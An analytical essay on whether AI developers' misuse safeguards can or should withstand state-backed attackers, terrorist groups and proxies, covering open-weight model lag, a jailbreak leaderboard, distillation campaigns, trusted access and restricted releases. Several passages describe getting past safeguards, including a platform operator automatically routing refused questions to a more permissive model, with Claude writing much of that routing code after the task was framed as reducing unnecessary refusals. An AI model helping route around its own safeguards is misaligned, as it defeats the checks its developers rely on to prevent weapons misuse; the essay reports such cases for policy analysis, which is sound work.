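AI may help weaker attackers more than it helps states. Anthropic writes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks names non-state actors taking down critical infrastructure as the main cybersecurity concern. But a state can get faster even while a lone hacker catches up with it, so a shrinking gap doesn't show that the state's uplift is small.

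How much a state gains depends on the type of harm. A model may add little to an attack on a power grid, because the most capable states could probably carry one out before these models existed, and fear of retaliation may restrain them more than a shortage of skill. It may add a great deal to espionage, which states already conduct every day and which is limited mainly by staff time. A developer can therefore reasonably say that states gain little in cyber operations if it counts only catastrophes, but not if it also counts mass theft of data.

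### How far behind are the substitutes?

A state that loses access to a commercial model can still use other AI models, possibly from the same company. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a restricted biology question in one of Anthropic's apps, a weaker model answers instead. Since August 2026, that model has been Claude Opus 5. Its own classifiers still apply, but a customer used it to draft the orthopoxvirus grant application. For questions that Opus 5 does answer, the extra safeguards on Fable 5 deny a state only the difference in capability between the two models.

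Open-weight models are the most important alternative, because no company can withdraw them. Epoch AI compares them with closed models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Zhang cites a longer lag of six months to a year.

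The gap is somewhat wider in cyber operations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on narrow tasks, and matched Claude Opus 4.5, seven months older, on longer simulated attacks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

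| What the tests covered | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities, October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capabilities, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Cyber, earlier open-weight models | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Cyber, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The two organizations use different tests, so the last two rows don't show that the cyber gap grew. These figures may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The private tests may exaggerate it, though, if the testers ran the open models through inferior hosting services. A gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, thought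 GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber operations at its release, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models.

None of these figures measures the biology that matters for weapons. The gap there could be longer, because open-weight developers may leave dangerous material out of their training data, or because they can't copy answers that closed models refuse to give. It could be shorter if a state fine-tuned an open-weight model on its own laboratory data. The substitutes argument is therefore least certain for biological weapons, where a mistake could kill the most people.

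Anthropic concedes that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of gaining access to the biological capabilities of Mythos 5, the stronger model, without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were making this a priority.

### What a delay of a few months is worth

For a weapons program that takes years, a four-month wait makes little difference. Suppose a program needs 48 months without AI, and a model would let it work a third faster and finish in 36. If the state has to wait four months for an equally good open-weight model, it finishes in 37. In general, the time lost is

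L × (1 − 1/s)

where *L* is the lag and *s* is how many times faster the model makes the work. A model that doubled the program's speed would make the wait cost two months. No speedup can make it cost more than the lag itself, because the program could simply do everything four months later than planned.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner explains why such delays are temporary. She distinguishes policies that target the frontier from those that target a fixed level of capability. Helping someone make a particular pathogen is a fixed capability, and once one model has it, cheaper models soon gain it too. Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", which is worth having if society uses it to prepare. Four months is enough to warn laboratories or tighten screening of DNA orders, but probably too short to develop a new vaccine.

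Blocking can be worth much more in cyber operations, because attackers and defenders are in a continuing race. If defenders have the newest model and a hostile intelligence service has one from six months ago, the defenders can find and fix flaws that the service's model can't yet find. They get another head start each time a better model comes out. The lag is valuable for as long as it lasts, but only if defenders get access first and install their fixes promptly.

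An October experiment that Epoch AI lists shows how easily they can lose that advantage. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and attackers can study that code to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A state that no commercial provider would serve could do the same with a downloaded model.

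### Which states could not fill the gap?

Every state can download open-weight models, but few have access to anything stronger. Of the four countries Mauroni names, only China has companies that build models close to the frontier, including Z.ai, which makes the GLM series. The Chinese government may be able to use versions that these companies haven't released, so its lag behind the frontier could be shorter than the published figures. Russia, Iran and North Korea would mostly have to wait for someone else to publish a stronger model, or steal one. Limited hardware would not delay them for long, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year.

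The case for excluding state-backed attackers from safeguard design is therefore strongest when the state has a mature weapons program and its own AI industry. Such a state already has most of the expertise and can replace most of what a commercial model provides. A state with a new program and no AI industry could gain more from a commercial model and would have more trouble replacing it. The argument for exclusion is weaker for that state, so a policy should not treat all states as one type of attacker.

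The substitutes argument also creates a problem for developers, because novices can download open-weight models too. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that these models are cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards. If a substitute that is a few months behind makes blocking states pointless, it makes blocking novices largely pointless too. A developer could answer that novices are less able to set up and modify a large model, but this difference will shrink as the software becomes easier to use. A developer that still thinks delaying novices by a few months is worthwhile needs another reason to dismiss the same delay for a small state program, such as the cost or difficulty of imposing it.

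## Could any safeguard keep out an attacker with a state's resources?

Anthropic's case for leaving state attackers out of its safeguards' scope depends partly on how hard they are to stop. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had doubted from the start that it could make its models highly robust against state misuse on its own, although it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. To show how much harder the levels above ASL-3 would be, it cited RAND's study of model theft, which called the highest of the study's own five security levels "currently not possible".

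The argument is about what one company can do alone, so it leaves open what a company could do with government help or if its competitors took the same measures. It is also about high robustness, and a safeguard that a state can eventually get past may still delay the state, limit how much it can do, or reveal its activity.

### RAND's finding concerns stolen weights

RAND's Security Level 5 (SL5) describes a system that could plausibly thwart most OC5 operations, which are the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Under SL5, a developer would keep stored weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, build eight independent layers of security, and buy hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers. In 2024, RAND concluded that nobody could yet do all this, and that it would probably require help from the national security community. Some of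 the experts RAND interviewed thought much weaker measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

RAND limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and left out misuse of a service by people with ordinary access. Misuse is easier to defend against in one respect, because every request goes through the developer, who can record it, block it or ban the account, whereas a thief who succeeds once can run the model unobserved. It is harder in another, because a developer can restrict access to its weights but has to let strangers use its product, and a jailbreak can work however secure the data center is.

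RAND's finding is therefore weak evidence on whether classifiers and account checks could stop a state. It matters indirectly, because a state that can steal the weights doesn't need to get past those safeguards. But only a few states can mount OC5 operations, so the finding is a poor reason to give up on stopping a weaker state program or a proxy.

The finding is also partly out of date. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that developers can use proven technologies to build SL5 facilities for running trained models today. These facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not suit a chatbot with millions of users, but a developer might be able to use one to serve its most dangerous model to a few vetted customers.

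### Rescorla's argument about misuse

Eric Rescorla, an internet security specialist, argues more directly in a working draft, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), that "[i]t is not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users."

His first reason is that users can phrase a request in endless ways and models behave unpredictably, so refusal training and filters will always miss something. Developers and researchers are in an arms race, and he doubts that jailbreaking will become hard in the near future, if ever. His second reason is that sophisticated users can turn to open-weight models and remove their refusal training with little loss of ability. He thinks the most a developer can do is force these users to supply their own computers and accept slightly worse results.

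Rescorla concludes that defenses against chemical and biological weapons will mostly have to be physical. Governments and suppliers can restrict precursor materials, watch for attempts to buy them, and check requests to synthesize dangerous agents, while police and intelligence agencies look for the people involved.

His argument about open-weight models depends on how far those models lag behind, which varies by field and is least certain for biology. Even if he is right that prevention is impractical, a state that has to use a weaker model is still worse off. The physical defenses he describes also work better against terrorists than against governments. A state may be able to make its own precursors and synthesize its own DNA, and its police are unlikely to investigate its own weapons program.

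### What the best safeguards withstand

Tests from the same month as Rescorla's draft suggest that some developers are doing better in the arms race than others. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the research organization FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. Each attack combined techniques from a set of 67, mostly adapted from public sources. The researchers assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

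The researchers tested attacks that passed two screening rounds on 72 harmful requests in each of five areas: biology, chemistry, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
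|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

Both prices are below RAND's $1,000 budget for an OC1 operation, the weakest level. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a particular attacker would pay. Results also differ by area. The expert-chosen attacks produced no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, though they had produced ten on the previous version.

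The two zeros show that developers can block attacks that easily succeed against other models. Timm and colleagues attribute these results to more than a year of work on layered defenses at both companies. The results partly answer Rescorla, but they don't show that either model could withstand an attack by a state. The researchers left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, which a professional team would certainly try, and they note that passing their test does not guarantee security.

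The sample was also small compared with the number of possible attacks. With no successes in 1,000 random attempts, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the combinations work. But there were over 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 of them could work without contradicting the result.

The cost estimates also don't show that a state would fail. According to Timm and colleagues, the cost of breaking the models varies by more than a hundredfold, and the most resistant model costs more than roughly $5,800 to break, possibly far more. But an OC4 operation has up to $10 million, so the tests would have to rule out much more expensive attacks.

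### What happens when attackers can switch models

An attacker can choose the cheapest model to jailbreak among those able to give the answer they need. If all four models in the FAR.AI tests could do a task, finding a jailbreak would cost about $58, whether the best-protected model would cost $6,000 or $6 million. Bringing Grok 4.5, the cheapest to jailbreak, up to Gemini's level would raise the price to $278.

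When only the most capable model can do a task, however, the attacker has no substitute, so that model's safeguards matter a great deal. A developer therefore gains most from strong safeguards on abilities that no weakly protected model has. For other abilities, the industry gains more by improving its weakest safeguards. One company can't improve its competitors' safeguards, and this limit supports Anthropic's point about acting alone better than RAND's finding about theft does.

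Anthropic reported a case of such switching in September 2026. Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, was trying to copy the cyber abilities of leading American models before it released GLM-5.3. It tried Claude Fable first, but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made the attempts less effective. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

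Fable's safeguards thus worked against Zhipu, a large, skilled organization, but Zhipu continued by other means, partly by using an older model with weaker safeguards that Anthropic still offered. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much the switch hindered it.

The operator of the chikungunya research platform went further and automated the switching. A test before each release checked that questions Claude would normally refuse went to a more permissive model. Anthropic found that Claude had written much of the switching code because the operator had described the task as reducing unnecessary refusals.

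### Knowing who is asking

Safeguards designed to withstand state-backed attackers would depend less on judging each question and more on knowing who the customer is. Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biology requires information about accounts and institutions, as well as stored records that can reveal misuse.

Anthropic can require proof of identity from accounts that appear to resell Claude or to operate from countries it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. These checks stop people who have only a stolen credit card, but a state can pass them because it issues identity documents itself.

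The developer therefore also has to find out who owns and funds a business customer, which can be difficult. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company MiniMax used a shell company to run a service that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and the shell company had no obvious links to MiniMax. Checking the shell company's employees might have revealed nothing wrong. An intelligence agency could hide its ownership at least as well.

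Trusted access uses the same information to decide what each customer can do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for security professionals. Daybreak Blue removes some of the safeguards on general models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for advanced security work. OpenAI verifies users' identities, monitors their activity, restricts what they may use the models for, and has them sign legal statements. Since September, it has also required individual users to log in with physical security keys, which makes their accounts harder to steal.

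Approved users can get far more help than the public can. On OpenAI's own test of advanced cyber requests, its specialist model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. A state might gain more from one Daybreak Red account than from months of jailbreaking. Trusted access therefore makes the public product less useful to a state, but gives the state a strong reason to infiltrate or hack an approved customer.

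### Restricted release: Mythos Preview and Astra

A developer can also withhold an entire model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. Dataconomy (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had limited the model to around 50 organizations. Anthropic later announced it was extending this access program, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organizations in more than fifteen countries.

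The restriction failed on the first day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes how a small group on a private Discord channel reached the model through a contractor's systems by guessing its web address. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that about two weeks later the group was still using the model, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. This may be the vendor key leak that Anthropic described in August.

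If an informal online group could get in, an intelligence agency with a recruit at a contractor probably could too. Each additional organization adds a possible way in. If every organization independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an intruder through, a program with 50 members would have about a 39% chance of at least one intrusion a year, and one with 200 members about 87%. The 1% is only an assumption, but the calculation shows why a program becomes harder to protect as it expands to help more defenders.

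OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra, releasing the model widely but restricting its most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Fortune (2026) reported that the small group with full access included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, which OpenAI declined to name. Two days later, OpenAI said that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get the model "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

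This lets far more people benefit from Astra, but it also gives anyone with an ordinary account a model with the dangerous ability to try to jailbreak, which people without access to Mythos Preview didn't have. Only refusal training, classifiers and monitoring protect against misuse by these users. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this large improvement, a patient attacker can keep looking for jailbreaks like the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse, though they would then have to get past the classifiers.

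OpenAI wrote in an announcement that its safeguards must "robustly prevent malicious actors" from using Astra for the most serious attacks, and judged them good enough for release. It did not exclude states from "malicious actors" in the announcement, but it did not claim to have tested the safeguards against an attacker with a state's resources.

### Copying campaigns and the limits of account controls

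Chinese AI companies' attempts to copy Claude provide the best public evidence on how account controls hold up against a large organization. The companies used distillation, training one model on another model's answers. Distillation is a normal technique, but Anthropic prohibits unauthorized copying of its models and doesn't offer Claude in China. Anthropic attributed copying campaigns to seven companies, including these five.

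| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak; nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation |
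| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

These figures and attributions come from Anthropic, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report, presents them as allegations. Anthropic did not claim that the Chinese government directed the copying, so the campaigns are not evidence of state-backed misuse. They are relevant because the companies have money and technical staff comparable to those of a well-funded state program.

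Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account. When Anthropic banned the pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Some of its accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests the same suppliers were selling access to several companies. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them so it can act against them together. This is more promising than banning accounts one by one, but it came too late to prevent more than 151 million exchanges.

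A weapons team would need to ask far fewer questions. If it asked 100, that would be less than one millionth of Alibaba's total, so a system that looks for heavy use would probably miss them. But the team would also have to get past classifiers that block weapons questions. Alibaba mostly didn't, because the copying campaigns concentrated on programming, data analysis and reasoning. The campaigns show that a rich organization can keep getting accounts, but not that it can get a model to answer questions about weapons.

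Copying can also make those classifiers irrelevant, because the original developer's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Anthropic found that a model trained on a leading model's answers can help with dangerous biology or cyber work, even if the answers contain little about either subject. A state could therefore collect millions of harmless answers and use them to improve a model it controls.

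Rescorla doubts that developers can exclude all such traffic. He compares an earlier campaign of just over 3 million exchanges with the more than 2 billion queries a day that OpenAI was reportedly serving in 2025. Developers can also make answers less useful for copying. For example, Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, although some companies found ways around this.

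Anthropic has seen no copying attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. This is some evidence that restricted release at least keeps attackers from operating at scale. A Discord group may be able to get into a restricted program, but thousands of fake accounts sending millions of requests would be much easier to notice among a few hundred approved customers.

### Slowing, limiting and exposing a state

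None of these measures has been shown to stop a determined state, but stopping one is not the only possible aim. In the bird flu case, the safeguards reduced the help the researcher got but did not end the work. A limit on accounts might restrict an espionage group to a few targets instead of hundreds. It would do little against a biological weapons team that needs only a few answers.

Monitoring can also expose what a state is doing. OpenAI's monitoring systems now review high-risk users' activity over a longer period, which helps them catch misuse spread over several conversations. Anthropic argues that AI companies can see potentially dangerous research that even governments can't. For example, the scientist who asked Claude to keep a toxin's identity vague in progress reports had already revealed it to Anthropic.

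Blocking an attacker sometimes conflicts with exposing the program they work for. If a developer closes the attacker's account, the attacker may move to a model that nobody monitors. Leaving the account open may reveal more about the program, but it may also help the attacker in the meantime. Keeping it open is easier to justify during early research planning than during an active hacking campaign.

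### The costs to everyone else

Stricter safeguards also affect honest users, who far outnumber state-backed attackers. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to a state-backed attacker, and a check catches every attacker but wrongly flags 1% of honest users. The check would flag about 1,000 honest users for each attacker. A developer can reduce the number of honest users flagged by applying the check only to the most dangerous functions, which fewer of them use.

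Safeguards already hinder some of security researchers' work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they might interrupt work that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity. Trusted access solves much of this problem for people who qualify, but it does less for independent researchers who can't easily prove what they do. Delays in approving defenders also give attackers more time to exploit flaws.

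Long-term monitoring reduces users' privacy because the developer has to keep their conversations. Rescorla points out that stored conversations can leak, and that a court ordered OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs in a case brought by the New York Times. Many people discuss their health or finances with chatbots. Identity checks would add to the risk by linking those conversations to verified names.

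Some business customers avoid this by using services that keep no records, but the chikungunya platform used one of these services to hide its requests. A developer could prevent this by requiring records for all customers, but those with legitimate secrets would lose their protection. A narrower rule would require records only for the most capable models or for sensitive biology and cyber functions. The developer would know less about what a state does with weaker models, but it would hold far less information about ordinary users.

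Unauthorized resale also creates privacy problems. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent some of their customers' requests to Claude, probably without telling them. Anthropic therefore saw surveillance data from a user it thought was affiliated with the Chinese army, and working passwords for a Russian government database. This information may be valuable to Western governments, but the requests also contained private data from ordinary companies.

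Users in excluded countries are harmed most directly, since they can lose access to a model entirely. Civilian scientists who follow the rules lose Claude's help, while the operator of the chikungunya platform regained it soon after a ban. Users who turn to resellers also risk having their conversations saved and sold to AI companies.

A developer could instead offer trusted access to particular civilian institutions in those countries. But it would need reliable evidence about who funds their work and who receives the results, and much of that evidence would have to come from the government whose weapons program the developer was trying to keep out.

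## Are terrorist groups and state proxies the attackers that matter most?

Terrorist groups and state proxies fall between amateurs, whom developers design their safeguards to stop, and state programs, which developers mostly leave out. They may have trained specialists, money and a strong wish to kill many people, but few could build their own AI model. Critics argue that this combination makes them more dangerous than either lone amateurs or states. The evidence for this claim is good for conventional weapons and hacking, but much less clear for pandemics.

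### Two separate claims

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI safety work focuses too much on one imagined attacker, the "lone wolf virus terrorist", and neglects terrorist groups and states. They also think it focuses too much on one weapon, the virus. Making and using sarin, a nerve agent, takes different steps, so they want separate tests for chemical weapons, homemade explosives and biological agents that don't spread from person to person.

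Either claim could be true without the other, and a developer could address only one of them. Testing whether a lone novice could make sarin would address the claim about weapons but ignore groups. If the developer instead gave a team of virologists a model and asked them to plan a pandemic, the test would cover groups but not address the claim about weapons.

The claim about weapons is the easier one to defend. A model's skill at virology can differ from its skill at chemical synthesis, so reassuring results on viruses are weak evidence about sarin. Hersman and Nelson complained that some companies publish pandemic tests without saying whether the same models could help with chemical or explosive attacks. This was never entirely true of Anthropic, whose 2025 public challenge used chemical weapons questions. It has since published a trial with chemists and recently added classifiers for high-yield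 explosives and weapons development. But outside reviewers pointed out that its chemical evidence is still thin, since only three experts had assessed help with chemical weapons.

Hersman and Nelson offer less support for their claim about actors. Their main example is Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector who took a dozen test tubes to a White House briefing in 2023. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe. He is a trained scientist, so the demonstration concerns what a model can do for an expert, but it doesn't show that any group or state was seeking the same help. The claim is also more accurate about safeguards than about thresholds. Anthropic had counted help to expert teams as dangerous since 2025 but had built no safeguards specifically to stop such teams.

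They also suggest that someone who uses AI for a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. If so, developers could treat small plots as early warnings. But the most ambitious terrorist weapons program on record started with biological agents and turned to chemical ones when those failed.

### What Aum Shinrikyo achieved, and where it failed

That program belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult with tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. The cult recruited from Japan's best universities. Its work on nerve agents was led by a chemist with a master's degree, and its work on biological weapons by a former graduate student in virology.

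The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. On March 20, 1995, it released sarin on crowded trains in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people by the usual count. Nobody is known to have died from its biological attacks.

| Part of the program | What went wrong | Could a model's advice have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | The cult sprayed a harmless vaccine strain over part of Tokyo | It could have explained why nobody fell ill, but not supplied a dangerous strain |
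| Botulinum toxin | The cult never produced an effective toxin, for reasons that remain unclear | Possibly, if the problem was laboratory technique |
| Sarin factory | The cult planned to make tonnes but never got the plant working as intended | With some process problems, but probably not with building and running the plant |
| Subway attack | Members feared a police raid, made an impure batch in a hurry, and released it crudely | With planning the release, but not with the police |

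The biological failures support Mauroni's view that getting the right strain is a big obstacle, which advice doesn't remove. The chemical work is more worrying, because the cult made a nerve agent without any AI. Its remaining problems were production at scale and delivery. In Anthropic's June 2026 trials, chemists who had a model also ran into problems of scale that the model could not solve, but teams planning a biological attack said it helped them most with delivery. A model might therefore have made the subway attack deadlier without giving the cult the arsenal it wanted.

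Saving time might have helped Aum more than any one piece of advice. The group worked on these weapons for about five years before the police raided its buildings. If a model lets a group learn something in three failed attempts instead of ten, the group is in much less danger from the police.

Aum's results also show how much a group's ability to make chemical and biological weapons can differ. With the same money and leaders, the cult made a chemical agent but failed to make a biological one. A developer that tested for only one of these would have misjudged the cult, which is Hersman and Nelson's point about weapons.

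### Can anyone name such a group today?

Mauroni challenges people who warn about AI-assisted bioterrorism to name an existing terrorist group that wants to carry it out. He asks whether they are still imagining apocalyptic cults, and complains that nobody wants to identify specific groups with both the intent and the capability.

The record since Aum mostly supports him. In 2006 and 2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs, but the victims died from the explosions, not the gas. Its successor, Islamic State, had about 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's. Between 2015 and 2017 it made mustard gas, but only at low concentrations. Several jihadists elsewhere tried to make ricin, a poison from castor beans, but none managed to use it.

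Terrorists have killed far more people with simpler methods than with biological weapons. In 2016, a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, and the FBI concluded that a US government scientist who researched biological weapons had sent them. Since even an expert killed so few people this way, a rational terrorist might well choose a gun over a biological weapon.

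Islamic State is still a partial counterexample to Mauroni's argument. It wanted chemical weapons enough to set up production, but it lacked the ability to make good ones. A better model could improve that ability, so the failures of groups that had no such help are limited evidence about groups that do. Intent could change too, since some groups may choose guns only because more ambitious weapons have been so unreliable. But they would first need some confidence in the new weapon, and so far expert reviewers have found critical gaps in every attack plan that Anthropic's test teams wrote with a model.

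The standard in Mauroni's challenge would also have failed before Aum's subway attack. Few people outside Japan could have named the group in 1993, when it was already spraying anthrax.

Some members of terrorist groups have the training to use technical advice. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog examined the education of 335 terrorists and found that engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had attended university. Some groups are also using AI for more than propaganda. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group. They had asked AI for help planning attacks and designing explosives, and Islamic State had sent people to teach the group how to use it. None of this involved chemical or biological weapons.

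Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thinks such conventional attacks are the more likely danger. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, he compares the Boston Marathon bombing, in which five people died, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve. The comparison probably overstates what advice can do, because the Oklahoma City bombers also had military training. His example of help for a group is better. Militants who capture an advanced weapon could have a model translate its foreign-language manual. They would already have the weapon and people willing to fire it, so a translation might be all they need.

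Brobst strengthens the case for considering more kinds of weapons, but not for prioritizing groups over lone attackers. His examples include the January 2025 Cybertruck bombing in Las Vegas, which police described as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device.

### Righetti's case for worrying about loners

Lone attackers could be the greater danger simply because there are so many potential ones. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how likely it is that an individual or very small group will engineer a virus and cause an epidemic. His model multiplies six quantities:

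expected deaths per year = A × L × (1 − O) × R × E × D

*A* is the number of people of a given type, *L* is the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, and *O* is the share whom existing defenses would catch or stop. *R* is the share who would try in a given year, *E* is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does. Righetti works through the first four for three types of people and adds up the results.

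He compares today's baseline with a future in which AI has crossed two thresholds. In that future, a controlled trial has found that AI enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make an influenza virus, and an expert panel has judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. The table gives his central estimates, with the baseline before each arrow.

| Type of person | Number of people | Share who could make the virus | Number per million who would try each year |
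|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at 20%, and the deaths from such an epidemic at 2.5 million. With these inputs, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. (The results come from simulations over wide ranges, so multiplying the central estimates only roughly reproduces them.) Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) reviewed the work, and their median estimate was an increase from 0.1% to 0.6%.

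Most of the extra risk in the table comes from people with less training than a PhD. If we ignore the chance of getting caught and multiply the columns, PhDs account for about half of the expected attempts by capable people in the baseline, but only about a tenth with AI. The risk from PhDs doubles, but millions of less trained people become able to do what PhDs can do. A developer that believed these numbers would have good reason to keep its safeguards focused on novices.

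Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. Nobody has good data on how many people would try to engineer a virus in a given year, and if his guess is ten times too high, his result is too. His 90% range for the yearly chance with AI is 0.15% to 13%. He also assumes no further safeguards and describes a capability that AI may not have had when he wrote. In the trial of 153 novices described earlier, mid-2025 models did not significantly improve participants' ability to complete laboratory tasks.

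Righetti doesn't claim that lone attackers are more dangerous than groups or states, and he leaves state misuse and agents such as anthrax for separate analysis. In his model, AI adds about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. If an expert group had a 50% chance of causing one each time it tried, one extra attempt every 55 years would add roughly as much. At a 20% chance, it would take one every 22 years. Groups have made too few serious attempts to tell whether either rate is realistic, so I would not rank them clearly above or below lone attackers for pandemic risk.

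### Why proxies don't fit the argument about states

The case for not designing safeguards to withstand states is that states already have experts and can switch to another model if a company blocks them. A state proxy may have less access to experts and other models. Its sponsor might send money, parts and trainers but keep its best scientists and its own AI models at home, because it would have trouble explaining their presence if an enemy captured them. The proxy can use a commercial model for the missing expertise without the sponsor having to send anyone.

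Proxies may also be more willing than their sponsors to use a biological weapon. A government that used one would risk retaliation against its cities and army. Its proxy may have less to lose, and the government can deny involvement. A small amount of uplift to a proxy could therefore matter more than a large amount to its sponsor.

Sponsors have reasons to hold proxies back, however. Other governments might still blame them for a proxy's attack, and a contagious disease could spread to their own people. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because officials believed that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda. He had no such weapons, and the episode is a warning against assuming that states will arm terrorists with their worst weapons. But a proxy that can get technical help from an AI model depends less on its sponsor's willingness to help.

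Proxies can download open-weight models like everyone else. But a militia may not have the hardware and staff to run and modify a large one, so losing access to a commercial service could set it back by more than the few months that open-weight models usually lag behind commercial ones.

### The missile engineers in Yemen

The closest public case to this kind of attacker is a weapons cell in northern Yemen that Anthropic reported in September 2026. The cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of over 2,000 kilometers, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. It used Claude Code instead of human software engineers to write the programs that guide and steer a missile in flight. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research, and a third reviewing that code.

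The cell already had weapons hardware and people who understood it, so it was far from a novice. It apparently lacked programmers, whom a commercial model is unusually good at replacing. Even with Claude's help, the cell's test firing of a guided rocket appears to have failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon.

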